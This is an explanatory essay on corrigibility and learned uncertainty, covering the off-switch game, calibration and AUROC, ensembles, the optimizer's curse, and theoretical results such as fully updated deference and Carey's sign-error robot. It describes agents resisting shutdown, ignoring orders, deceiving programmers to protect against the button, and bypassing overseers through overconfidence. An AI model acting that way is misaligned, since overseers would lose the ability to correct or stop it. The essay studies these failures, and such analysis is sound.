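# Are learned uncertainty estimates reliable enough to make AI systems accept correction?

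## Corrigibility and how a machine estimates its own uncertainty

An AI system is corrigible if it lets people correct it, change it or switch it off. One proposal for achieving this relies on uncertainty, because a system that is unsure what people want has a reason to let them step in. Suppose an assistant that tidies a user's drive finds 400 old video files, estimates that the user no longer wants them, and is about to delete them permanently. The user sees the notice and reaches for the stop button. If the assistant is certain of its estimate, it will judge that the interruption only delays a useful job. If it puts a 10% chance on being wrong, it has reason to value the interruption, because a user who reaches for the button probably wants the files.

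A system that is unsure what people want, and treats their intervention as information about what they want, has a reason to let them intervene. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this argument mathematically, and in the model a robot's reason to accept shutdown grows with its uncertainty. The theorist chooses how uncertain the robot is, but a real assistant has to learn its uncertainty estimate from data, and that estimate may be far too low. An assistant that estimates its uncertainty at 0.1% instead of 10% has hardly any reason to obey the off switch, and if users sometimes press it by mistake, the assistant may have a reason to keep running.

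### What corrigibility asks of a system

The term comes from *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015), which sets four minimum requirements. A corrigible system tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It does not manipulate or deceive them. It tends to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons when they break, or at least reports the fault. It also preserves people's ability to correct it as it modifies itself or builds new systems. Stopping on request is only part of corrigibility, but most of the formal work studies that part.

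An agent can resist shutdown without having a survival instinct, because an agent that maximises a fixed utility function (a numerical score for outcomes) will usually score higher if it keeps running. An obvious fix is to give the agent some utility for shutting down when someone presses a shutdown button, but Soares and colleagues proved that the amount is hard to set. Suppose the agent expects 10 units of utility from continuing to run. If shutting down gives it 2, it gains by keeping people from pressing the button, through deception if that works. If shutting down gives it 20, it gains by provoking them to press it. Making the two amounts equal removes both incentives in their simple model, but it leaves the agent indifferent to shutdown, with no reason to keep the button working.

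Uncertainty about its goal might give an agent that positive reason, but Soares and colleagues doubted that it would be enough. They imagined programmers who tell an agent to maximise people's internal satisfaction and leave it to find out what satisfies them. The agent would study whether opiates or stimulants work better, and would still resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people. It is uncertain about what satisfies people, but its hypotheses don't include the possibility that "internal satisfaction" was a bad target. This is a case of misspecification, where the set of hypotheses leaves out the truth, and no amount of uncertainty within that set fixes the problem.

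Later papers still use their framing. Nayebi (2026) defines corrigibility by restating their list of conditions for safe shutdown, and Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, use a formal variant that they call shutdown instructability.

### Uncertain about what

The assistant may not know whether a backup disk holds a second copy of the videos, but it can find out by checking. It may also not know whether the user would mind losing them. This second kind of uncertainty, about what the people a system serves want, is called preference uncertainty, and the safety argument depends on it. An assistant can know everything about the files and still not know what their owner wants.

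Uncertainty also differs by source. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness or real disagreement in the data, so more data of the same kind does not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, which more data could reduce. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, contrast a coin flip, which nobody can predict, with the meaning of the Swahili word "kichwa". A person who speaks no Swahili may be just as unsure whether it means head or tail, but can look it up. A 50% estimate from the assistant might rest on ten thousand similar users, half of whom kept such files, or on no relevant experience at all. It deserves much less trust in the second case.

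Hüllermeier and Waegeman add that whether uncertainty is reducible depends on the setting, since a new kind of measurement can resolve uncertainty that more of the old kind could not. Asking the user a question is one such measurement. If the habits of ten thousand other people leave a system 50% sure of what this user wants, one reply from the user settles it. Both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty can therefore give a system grounds for deference, which means leaving a decision to a person instead of acting on its own estimate. Epistemic uncertainty is harder to learn to estimate, because it concerns what the training data lacks.

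Epistemic uncertainty matters most under distribution shift, when the inputs a system meets in use differ from those it trained on. Inputs far from the training data are called out of distribution. An assistant that learned from office workers' folders would face such inputs on a film editor's drive, where huge files with meaningless names may be the only copies of the raw footage. Its epistemic uncertainty should rise there, but it may not. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) warns that even very large models can make confident errors on unfamiliar inputs.

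### Where the number comes from

The estimate that takes the least computation is the probability that a network already outputs. A classifier computes a raw score for each option, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. The largest probability then serves as the confidence. It depends only on the differences between the scores, so with two options, a lead of 2 gives 0.88 and a lead of 10 gives 0.99995, whether or not the network was trained on anything similar. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, sketch how a network using softmax can assign probability 1 to a point far outside its training data. In free text, different wordings of the same answer also split the probability between them. Yang and colleagues give the example of a question about Rwanda's capital, where a model can name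 Kigali at the start of its sentence or at the end. Researchers often address this by sampling several answers, grouping them by meaning and using the degree of agreement as the confidence.

A language model can also state its confidence when asked. This requires no access to the model's internals, but the stated figures cluster at high values. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, sampled ten responses per question from three open models and found that fewer than 5% of the stated confidences were below 0.5. The figures also clustered at high values when the answers were wrong. The wording of the request also matters. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, asked five small Qwen2.5 models for a number from 0 to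 100, and 13,121 of 15,000 replies were 90 or more. They also gave the models a choice between answering and passing, with one point for a right answer and two points off for a wrong one. Under this scoring, answering is the better choice whenever the chance of being right exceeds two thirds. The models nevertheless passed on 26.8% of the questions for which they had stated 90 or more.

An ensemble is several models trained separately on one task. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, start each network from different random weights, show each the whole training set in a different order, and average the predictions; they recommend five networks as a default. Where data is plentiful the networks should converge on similar answers, and far from the data they have more room to differ. Their disagreement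 thus measures epistemic uncertainty. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, gives the usual formula, in which entropy is a measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is:

epistemic uncertainty = entropy of the averaged prediction − average entropy of the individual predictions

Suppose four networks each give a file a 50% chance of being unwanted. The averaged prediction and the individual predictions each have an entropy of 1 bit, so the difference, which measures epistemic uncertainty, is zero. If two networks instead give 100% and two give 0%, the average is still 50% and its entropy still 1 bit, but each individual prediction has zero entropy, so the whole bit is epistemic. Networks that learned from the same data can make the same mistake, and the measure does not detect it because their predictions agree.

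Dropout sampling gets a similar spread of predictions from a single network. Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random selection of the network's units at each step. Gal and Ghahramani leave it on after training, run the same input through the network many times, and use the average output as the prediction and the variation as the uncertainty. They tried this on carbon dioxide readings from Mauna Loa in Hawaii, having networks predict well past the end of the record. The ordinary network confidently predicted a senseless value. Dropout sampling also gave a senseless value, but with a wide band of uncertainty. This is useful for a system that defers to humans, and Gal and Ghahramani suggest passing such uncertain inputs to a person, for instance in a post office that sorts letters by zip code.

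In a Bayesian last layer, as *Improved uncertainty quantification for neural networks with Bayesian last layer* (2023) defines it, the hidden layers have fixed weights and only the output layer has a probability distribution over its weights. The designer chooses a starting distribution, updates it on the data by Bayes' rule, and obtains a spread of predictions for each new input. Some researchers objected that this ignores uncertainty in the earlier layers. In *Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?*, Wilson, van der Heide and colleagues (2026) compared the last-layer method with one that applies the same linear approximation to all the weights, and found comparable estimates across regression, classification and language tasks. They still treat ensembles as the gold standard for performance, though ensembles require prohibitive amounts of computation. According to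 *RewardUQ* (2026), ensembles are also the main method in work on the uncertainty of reward models, which learn from human comparisons to predict how much people would like an output.

### Calibration and discrimination

Whichever method produces the number, someone has to check it against results. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the rate of being right. In the example of Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, a calibrated network that makes 100 predictions at 0.8 confidence gets 80 of them right. The standard summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts predictions into groups of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each group by its size:

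ECE = Σ (group size ÷ total) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Suppose the assistant makes ten predictions that the user does or does not want a file.

| Range | Confidence and outcome | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Weight | Gap × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9–1.0 | 0.97 right, 0.96 right, 0.94 wrong, 0.93 right | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.4 | 0.08 |
| 0.7–0.8 | 0.78 right, 0.76 wrong, 0.74 right, 0.72 right | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.4 | 0.00 |
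| 0.5–0.6 | 0.57 right, 0.53 wrong | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.01 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.08 + 0.00 + 0.01 = 0.09. Ten predictions are far too few to test calibration reliably, because even a perfectly calibrated model would get at least one of its four most confident predictions wrong nearly one time in five.

Discrimination is how well an uncertainty estimate ranks wrong answers as more uncertain than right ones, regardless of its absolute level. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses the usual measure, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. The seven right answers and three wrong ones in the table make 21 pairs. The right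 answer has the higher confidence in 13 of them, so the AUROC is 13/21, or 0.62.

Good calibration does not guarantee discrimination, the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. If the assistant gave all ten predictions a confidence of 0.70, its overall accuracy, the ECE would fall from 0.09 to zero. But Wang and colleagues point out that a constant score is useless for choosing when to ask, because it is the same for right and wrong answers. Ghosh and colleagues found a milder version of this problem on 842 questions, of which the models answered about 28% correctly. Confidence stated in words had an ECE of 0.037, compared with 0.070 for agreement among sampled answers, yet agreement separated right from wrong answers about twice as well by their measure. The stated confidence had a low ECE because it stayed close to the average success rate.

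An average can also hide the errors that matter most for deference. Suppose the assistant makes 1,000 predictions that a file is unwanted. In 950 cases its confidence is 0.70 and it is right 665 times, or 70%. In the other 50 its confidence is 0.99 but it is right only 35 times, also 70%. The ECE is 0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × 0.29 = 0.0145, which suggests good calibration. But if the assistant asks the user whenever its confidence is below 0.95 and otherwise deletes the file, all the deletions it makes without asking come from the group of 50. At 0.99 confidence, it should delete an average of 0.5 wanted files in that group, but it actually deletes 15.

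For high-risk uses, Guo and colleagues describe a stricter measure, the maximum calibration error, which is the largest gap in any group instead of the average gap. Here it is 0.29. Neither measure shows whether a system is overconfident or underconfident. That difference is crucial for correction because, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues observe, an underconfident agent will be ineffective and an overconfident one will be difficult to correct.

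## How uncertainty about preferences gives a reason to accept shutdown

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reduce the problem to a single decision. A robot that works for a human is considering an action, and she can switch it off unless it has disabled its off switch. The robot's only goal is to do what is good for her, but it does not know exactly what that is, and she cannot specify it completely. Whether the robot does better by leaving the switch enabled depends on how uncertain it is and how well she decides.

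### Moves and payoffs

The robot moves first and has three options. It can act at once and bypass the human, for instance by disabling the switch. It can switch itself off. Or it can announce the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off. The action is worth U to the human, where U may be negative, and switching off is worth zero.

| Robot's choice | Human would allow the action | Human would press the switch |
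|---|---|---|
| Act at once | U | U |
| Announce and wait | U | 0 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

Both players receive the same payoff, so they have no conflict of interest. They differ only in that the human knows U, while the robot has a probability distribution over U, called its belief. For the assistant that tidies a drive, waiting means showing the user a notice with a stop button. U is positive if the old videos are clutter and strongly negative if they are the only copies of family films.

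The incentive to wait, written Δ, is the expected value of waiting minus the expected value of the better of the other two options:

Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

E stands for the average over the robot's belief, and π(U) is the probability that the human lets the action proceed when it is worth U. If Δ is positive, the robot waits. If Δ is negative, the robot acts when it expects the action to do good and switches itself off when it expects harm.

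Uncertainty about a reward usually doesn't change what an agent does, because an agent that maximises expected reward behaves the same if a programmer replaces the range of possible rewards with their average. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that this holds only while the agent cannot learn more about the reward, and a human's decision whether to switch it off can teach it something. Lightning that cuts the power at random teaches it nothing. In that case π(U), the probability that the agent gets to act, is a constant p, so waiting is worth p × E[U], which never beats the better of acting and switching off. The agent therefore has a reason to leave itself exposed to shutdown by a person whose decision depends on U, but not by lightning.

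### A human who never errs

Suppose first that the human is rational, meaning that she allows the action whenever U is zero or more and stops it whenever U is negative. Theorem 1 of the off-switch paper covers this case:

Δ = min( Pr(U > 0) × E[U given U > 0], Pr(U < 0) × E[−U given U < 0] )

The first quantity in the brackets is the benefit the robot can expect to gain by waiting instead of switching itself off. The second is the harm it can expect to avoid by waiting instead of acting. The advantage of waiting is the smaller of the two, because the robot compares waiting with its best alternative. Neither quantity can be negative, so waiting is never worse in expectation than acting or switching off. If the robot gives any probability to both good and bad outcomes, waiting is strictly better, however confident it is.

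*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) works through an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which an assistant called Rob may book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking is worth something between −40 and 60 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking at once has an expected value of 10. If Rob asks first, Alice will agree with probability 0.6, and the booking is then worth 30 on average. Asking is therefore worth 18, and the gain from asking, Δ, is 8. If the range is instead −10 to 90, Rob is 90% sure that Alice wants the hotel. Booking at once is then worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5, so Rob still asks, but Δ is only 0.5.

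Theorem 1 guarantees only that Δ is not negative, but in practice its size matters more. For example, the robot's belief could be normal (bell-shaped) with mean μ = 1 and a standard deviation σ that measures how unsure the robot is. If the human is rational, then Δ = σφ(μ/σ) − μΦ(−μ/σ), where φ is the height of the standard normal curve at a point and Φ is the area under it to the left of that point.

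| Standard deviation σ | Chance that the action does harm | Incentive to wait Δ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31% | 0.40 |
| 1 | 16% | 0.083 |
| 0.5 | 2.3% | 0.0042 |
| 0.25 | 0.003% | 0.0000018 |

If σ should be 1 but the robot uses 0.25, it understates its uncertainty by a factor of four, and Δ shrinks by a factor of more than 46,000.

Such a tiny incentive would be enough if waiting did not lower the payoff, as the theorem assumes. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) drops that assumption, since the robot stands idle while a person listens and thinks. A household robot that asked before picking up each mug would be useless. If waiting lowers the payoff by c, the robot waits only if Δ exceeds c. Suppose c is 0.001, a thousandth of the action's average value. At σ = 1, Δ is well above c and the robot waits. At σ = 0.25 it acts, and under the correct belief it gives up about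 0.08 each time. Freedman and Gleave would accept a robot that skips the question when it is reasonably sure, provided that its uncertainty is calibrated.

The theorem assumes free feedback, among other things. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) also lists common payoffs, a single round of play and a human who knows everything the robot knows. Other theorists have shown that the result can fail if the robot has a wrong prior or learns until it has no doubt left.

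### A human who sometimes errs

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool with no adult on board. Nobody would want the car to give the child an off switch, because the car has little uncertainty about what it should do and the child can't judge whether it should stop.

To model people who fall somewhere between the toddler and the perfect judge, they use a human who errs mostly when little is at stake:

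π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β))

β measures how unreliable she is. At β = 0 she never errs, and as β grows her choice approaches a coin flip. If the action is worth three times β, she allows it 95% of the time. If it is worth a tenth of β, she allows it only 52% of the time, but a mistake then hardly matters.

Theorem 2 gives the incentive to wait for a fallible human when the robot's belief is normal with mean μ and variance σ²:

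Δ = σ² E[dπ/dU] − |μ| Pr(C)

C stands for a correction, in which the human overrules the robot's best guess. A correction stops an action the robot would have taken if μ is positive, and allows one it would have dropped if μ is negative. The term |μ| Pr(C) is what the robot would expect to lose if corrections arrived at random. The opposing term is σ² E[dπ/dU]. The derivative dπ/dU is the rate at which the chance of approval rises with U. Its average over the robot's belief measures how closely the human's decisions track the action's true worth, and is zero if corrections arrive at random.

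The proof uses a standard identity for a normal variable U and a smooth function f, E[U f(U)] = μ E[f(U)] + σ² E[f′(U)]. Setting f = π gives the value of waiting, μ E[π] + σ² E[dπ/dU]. If μ is positive, the best alternative is to act, which is worth μ, so the gain from waiting is σ² E[dπ/dU] − μ(1 − E[π]), where 1 − E[π] is the chance that the human stops the robot. If μ is negative, the best alternative is worth zero, so the gain is the full value of waiting, in which μ E[π] equals −|μ| times the chance that the human lets the action through.

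The formula shows how overconfidence can lead a robot to bypass a competent overseer. Suppose the human misjudges each action by a normally distributed error with standard deviation 0.5 and allows whatever looks positive to her. (This rule differs from the one above, but the theorem holds for any smooth π.) With the mean still at 1 and σ = 1, the two terms are 0.24 and 0.19, so Δ is about 0.05 and the robot waits. With σ = 0.25, they are 0.009 and 0.037, so Δ is −0.028 and the robot acts. The human is equally competent in both cases. The overconfident robot expects her to stop it about 4% of the time, nearly always by mistake, when she would actually stop it 19% of the time and usually be right. The robot could notice its error from this gap if it waited often enough, but it acts without waiting.

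In the extreme case, where the robot is certain of U, it gains nothing by waiting even if the human never makes mistakes, and any chance of human error makes waiting worse than its best alternative.

### The cost of adding doubt by hand

A designer might try to avoid overconfidence by making the robot very unsure of people's preferences. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider a designer who knows from market research how the value of an action varies across customers. Each customer also gives the robot a noisy signal of what she wants. The designer can make the robot more uncertain by having it treat these signals as noisier than they are.

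This does raise Δ. But the value the robot produces peaks when the variance of its belief equals that of the correct Bayesian belief. Beyond that point, extra doubt reduces that value because the robot is discarding what its customers told it. The value falls more steeply when the robot has more actions to choose from. A human with an off switch can veto a bad proposal but cannot make the robot propose a better one, so a robot that has discarded its information wastes her attention on poor suggestions. Remark 2 of the paper therefore recommends that designers represent uncertainty accurately and avoid underconfidence as well as overconfidence.

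Excess doubt makes a system less useful, especially one with thousands of possible actions, so commercial pressure will push σ down toward the system's own estimate of its uncertainty. Safety then depends on that estimate being reliable. A large estimate would be enough only if the designer could accept any amount of excess doubt.

### Any belief and any pattern of mistakes

Normal beliefs and smooth error curves are convenient but rarely realistic. The assistant's belief about the videos, for example, has two lumps: they are either clutter or precious. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, drop both assumptions. They treat a fallible human as a rational player who sometimes has the opposite preferences, which turns every mistake into a correct choice for the wrong goal. Since the human only says yes or no, the robot can ignore most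 of the detail in its belief. Five numbers are enough:

- the probability that the action is good;
- its average value if it is good;
- its average value if it is bad;
- the probability that the human decides correctly when it is good;
- the probability that she decides correctly when it is bad.

Acting beats waiting when

Pr(good) × Pr(human wrongly stops it) × average gain > Pr(bad) × Pr(human rightly stops it) × average loss

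The left side is what the robot expects to lose through mistaken vetoes and the right side what it expects to save through justified ones. (The published theorem and corollary contain slips in their symbols. This rule follows from the last line of the theorem's proof.)

Take an action worth either +1 or −1, and a human who errs 5% of the time in both directions. If the robot puts probability p on the action being good, it acts without waiting when 0.05p exceeds 0.95(1 − p), that is, when p exceeds 0.95. It waits only if its doubt is greater than 5%, the human's own error rate. (If p is below 0.05, it switches itself off.)

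Now suppose the robot is right 90% of the time but believes it is right 97% of the time. It estimates the value of acting as 0.97 − 0.03 = 0.94 and the value of waiting as 0.97 × 0.95 − 0.03 × 0.05 = 0.92, so it acts. The true values are 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80 for acting and 0.90 × 0.95 − 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.85 for waiting. Seven percentage points of overconfidence are enough to make the robot act without letting the human decide, which leaves both worse off.

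The worse the bad outcome would be, the more confident the robot must be to act without waiting. If the bad outcome is worth −10, the robot acts without waiting only when its confidence exceeds about 99.5%. The following table gives this threshold for different bad outcomes, with a good outcome always worth +1.

| Human's error rate | Bad outcome −1 | Bad outcome −10 | Bad outcome −100 |
|---|---|---|---|
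| 1% | 99% | 99.90% | 99.99% |
| 5% | 95% | 99.5% | 99.95% |
| 20% | 80% | 97.6% | 99.75% |

When the bad outcome is worth −10 and the human errs 5% of the time, the robot that is 97% confident waits, so its overconfidence does no harm. But a robot that is 99.9% confident and right only 90% of the time will act, and gets −0.10 on average, where waiting would have brought 0.805. Higher stakes therefore let a system be more overconfident before it stops waiting, but increase its loss if overconfidence does lead it to act. Overestimating the human's error rate can also make a robot act when it should wait. In the first column, a robot that thinks the human errs 20% of the time, when she really errs 5%, stops waiting at 80% confidence instead of 95%.

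Rob has less reason to ask when a mistake would do little harm. In the second hotel example, he is 90% sure the booking is good, and a good booking is worth 45 on average while a bad one is worth only −5. Neth calculates that Rob stops asking once the chance of a misleading answer passes about 1.2%. Beyond that point, 10% doubt is too little to make him ask, though it would be plenty if the harm were large. Someone who thinks Rob should still defer, because Alice should decide about her own holiday, needs a different argument.

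Because the rule compares the robot's doubt with the human's skill, measuring the doubt alone is not enough to apply it. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) found this in *Calibration Is Not Control*, which tested small language-model agents on household tasks in a text-based simulator. They returned to the same point in a task several times to compare continuing, handing over to an ideal expert, and quitting. Where the estimated risk of failure was above 0.7, handing over was the best choice in 46% of cases and quitting in 48%, because many of the tasks could not be rescued. Recalibrating the agents' confidence cut its calibration error from 0.463 to 0.006 but did not improve the decisions. With everything else unchanged, training the predictor on how well a handover turned out, instead of on whether the agent would fail, cut the average shortfall relative to the best choice from 0.51 to 0.09.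 The argument from uncertainty therefore needs good estimates of doubt, but a system that has them can still ask for help at the wrong moments if it misjudges what the human can do.

### Three tests for a learned estimate

The robot in the game has a belief about U, but most real systems have no such belief. Clark (2026) argues in *The Veto Variable* that a system is uncertain about its objective only if its designers build the objective in as something unknown, and that current methods for training language models instead optimise against fixed reward proxies. Clark grants that a system with calibrated uncertainty would have reason to preserve the off switch if the human were sufficiently rational, but he conjectures that trained systems lack such uncertainty by default.

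Researchers can measure only substitutes for the robot's belief, such as disagreement within an ensemble or a model's stated confidence. For a substitute to serve as that belief, its doubt must be large enough in its most confident judgements, rise with error on unfamiliar inputs, and persist after a search for the highest-scoring action.

Confident judgements matter most because the system acts on them without asking. Expected calibration error can be low even when some of these judgements are wrong, as it was for the 50 most confident file predictions in the earlier example. The relevant figure is the error rate above the confidence threshold, which takes a lot of data to establish when the stakes are high. To be 95% sure that a system fails less than 0.5% of the time when it acts alone, an evaluator needs about 600 independent cases with no failures. Few published calibration curves have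 that many cases in their top confidence group for a given kind of task.

Even a system whose confidence is right on average can fail if it is equally confident in every case. Suppose that 90% of an assistant's cases are familiar, and it is right in 98% of them, while the other 10% are unfamiliar and it is right in 70%. Its overall accuracy is 95.2%. If it uses that figure everywhere, it is perfectly calibrated on this mix of cases, but with payoffs of ±1 and a human error rate of 5% it never asks, and it averages 0.904 per case. If it knew which cases were unfamiliar, it would ask only about those and average 0.929. The gain comes entirely from the unfamiliar cases, where asking raises the average from 0.40 to 0.65. Asking every time would average only 0.902, so the assistant needs to know which cases to ask about. It could do worse than this example suggests, because the example assumes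 that the share of unfamiliar cases stays at 10%. If the system is moved to a new kind of user, nearly all of its cases may be unfamiliar.

The game's robot starts with one action in mind, but a real system usually picks the highest-scoring action from many, and that action's score tends to be too high. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse, and it is why the system's doubt needs to survive the search. An Effective Altruism Forum entry, *Optimizer's curse*, quotes the standard illustration by James Smith and Robert Winkler (2006), in which three options are all worth exactly zero and each estimate has a random error with standard deviation 1. On average, the best-looking option will seem to be worth 0.85.

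*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a general formula, for systems in which a language model proposes changes and keeps the one that measures best. If the measurements use fresh data, the winner's score exceeds its true value on average by

(1 − h²) × s × κ

Here s is the standard deviation of the scores, h² is the share of their variance that reflects real differences between the candidates, and κ is the expected maximum of as many standard normal draws as there are candidates. κ is 0.85 for three candidates and 2.5 for a hundred. If the true values of a hundred candidate actions have a standard deviation of 1, and the estimates add noise of the same size, then s is 1.41 and h² is 0.5. On average, the highest-scoring action will have an estimated value of 3.5 and a true value of 1.8.

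Allowing for this selection lowers the value the robot should expect from the action and raises the chance it should assign to harm. If the robot takes the score of 3.5 at face value, with an error of standard deviation 1, it estimates a 0.02% chance that the action does harm. If it allows for the selection, it estimates 0.6%, about thirty times more. The same problem can arise without competition between candidates. Under the same noise, an action that is truly worth −1 will look positive only 16% of the time, but in those cases it will look worth about +0.5 on average. A robot that proposes only actions that look good will not propose it in the other 84% of cases.

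An agent can correct for all this by shrinking each estimate toward the average by the factor h². This requires knowing how noisy the estimates are, and an overconfident system underestimates that noise. A learned system may also misjudge the noise by different amounts for different actions. If it searches for actions with high scores and low uncertainty, it will tend to choose ones whose scores are too high and whose uncertainty is underestimated, leaving it without a reason to wait for human input.

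## Theoretical results on when that reason disappears

Poor training may make a system underestimate its uncertainty. But theorists have found several situations in which a system stops deferring even when it reasons correctly from its designers' assumptions and everything it observes. In some, the system is confident and wrong, so better calibration would help. In others, it bypasses the human even though its probabilities are already right.

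### Russell's case for uncertain machines

Most of these results respond to a proposal by Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the off-switch paper. Engineers usually give a machine a fixed objective. Russell objects in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* that people may not be able to say what they want, so a machine that has to pursue their objectives will be uncertain what those are. A machine with a fixed and slightly wrong objective does more damage as it becomes more capable. Russell writes in lecture slides, "the better the AI, the worse the outcome". He expects building AI with fixed objectives to become untenable in real-world use because objectives are so hard to specify completely and correctly.

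Russell's alternative has three principles. The machine's only goal is to satisfy human preferences, it starts out uncertain about what they are, and it learns about them from human behaviour. Researchers call this setting an assistance game or, in older papers, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). The off-switch game is a very simple example. According to Russell, the machine's best behaviour in such games is to defer to people, ask permission and accept shutdown, so better AI gives better outcomes. He means this to hold at any level of intelligence. But a very intelligent machine will learn quickly, so its uncertainty may not last.

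### An agent with nothing left to learn

Once an agent has learned everything it can from people, it gains no new information from their decision to switch it off. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute calls this the problem of fully updated deference.

*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) uses an example to explain the problem. An agent has three equally likely theories of what humans want: a universe filled with blue paperclips, red paperclips, or yellow staples. The agent starts making blue paperclips, and a programmer lunges for the off switch, so the agent rules out blue paperclips. Let 1 be the most the agent could achieve under whichever remaining theory is true, and let v be what people would achieve by the same measure if they switched the agent off and pursued their own aims.

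| Agent's option | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Make only red paperclips, or only staples | 0.5 |
| Make half of each | 0.5 |
| Allow the shutdown | v |
| Resist, find out which theory is true, then act on it | 1 − cost of finding out |

Without the last option, the agent accepts shutdown whenever v exceeds 0.5. If it had a million equally likely theories instead of two, a guess would be worth only a millionth, and almost any overlap between its goal and what people want would be enough for it to accept shutdown. But the last option beats shutdown whenever the value lost in finding out is less than 1 − v, however many theories the agent started with. An agent that can foresee this will resist shutdown now, while it is still unsure.

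A designer might try to prevent this by making the agent believe that it cannot learn its goal by observing people, but then their use of the off switch would carry no information either, and the agent would act on the average of its theories. Deference is worthwhile only if people's behaviour reflects the goal, and in that case the agent can learn the goal from their behaviour. Clark points out that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had seen a version of the problem, in which a robot that has other sources for the same information may prefer to disable the switch, learn, and only then decide.

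In *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, Freedman and Gleave get a similar result by letting the off-switch game run for 100 rounds. The robot can take action a, worth −1 each time, or action b, worth +1, but it doesn't know these values. It proposes a, and the human tells it to switch off. It would comply in a one-round game, but with 99 rounds left it has a reason to stay on and ask about b. If it thinks b is equally likely to be worth +1 or −1, staying on is worth 49.5 on average and switching off is worth nothing. Its belief about b is reasonable, so better calibration would not change its choice. The problem is that the human has only two possible replies, and the robot takes "off" to mean "not that action".

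Freedman and Gleave repair the game by adding a third reply, "wait", for a human who wants to hear another proposal. If she says "off" instead, the robot can conclude that none of its actions is worth taking, so it has no reason to stay on.

*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* quotes Russell's answer to Yudkowsky, which relies on similar reasoning. Continuing to observe people is itself an action that may do harm, for instance if the robot is blocking the train tracks or using scarce resources. Unless observing is certain to be harmless, the robot has a reason to let people stop it. Russell also objects that the agent in the example gives zero probability to everything except three kinds of office supplies, which no sensible designer would allow. If the agent's theories leave out the exact truth but include a goal that differs from it by 0.1%, people would still get at least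 99.9% of what they could have had, and probably far more than they could achieve unaided.

Yudkowsky replies that an agent will stop investigating once gathering more evidence is no longer worthwhile, even if it is still uncertain, and will then act on the average of its remaining theories. He expects that, under any learning rule anyone currently knows how to state, this average will be far from what people value.

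If the agent's theories include the true goal, the argument is much weaker. An agent that refuses to shut down is then either right that people would be worse off without it or mistaken about a fact, and a more capable agent should make fewer such mistakes. On this view, the paperclip agent goes wrong because of the theories it started with, not because it learned more. But an agent that has settled on red paperclips has made no mistake by its own standards, so greater intelligence will not correct it. Someone still has to write a value-learning procedure that gives the right answer after unlimited data. Many supporters of corrigibility wanted it as protection in case that procedure is wrong, and uncertainty inside the procedure does not provide this protection. That uncertainty may still be useful while the agent has a lot left to learn.

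*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) offers a different defence. It distinguishes an agent's preferences before it receives an order from its preferences afterwards, and treats human interference as a credible signal that can change the agent's beliefs. On this account, an agent that defies an emphatic order must be badly confused about human preferences or care little about them. Misspecification can cause this confusion even in an agent that reasons correctly.

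### Theories that leave out the truth

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a game in which one wrong sign is enough to remove a robot's reason to accept correction. The robot chooses between a modest task worth 1 and an ambitious task worth either 2 or −50, depending on which of two equally likely preferences the human has. Only the human knows which it is. One time in ten, the programmers get a sign wrong, and the robot calculates that the ambitious task is worth +54 when it is actually worth −50.

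In 5% of games, therefore, a faulty robot works for a human to whom the ambitious task would be a disaster. She tells it to do the modest task, then orders it to shut down, and it ignores both orders. The robot starts with the right probabilities for her preference, but it has no doubt about its formula. The formula gives the ambitious task a value of either 2 or 54, so nothing the robot could learn about her preference would change its decision. These games lower the average result by 2.5. The other 95% can add at most 1.9, so the human loses on average whatever she does.

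Better calibration would solve this problem. If the robot allowed for a 10% chance that its formula had the wrong sign, and expected the human to give a random order 1% of the time, a shutdown order would raise its estimated probability of disaster from 5% to about 91%. Its estimate of the value of continuing would fall to about −43, so it would shut down.

But designers can build in that doubt only if they think of the error in advance. Carey argues that a reliably corrigible robot of this kind would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter, and that reasoning over all possible worlds and value functions is intractable. He prefers a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately.

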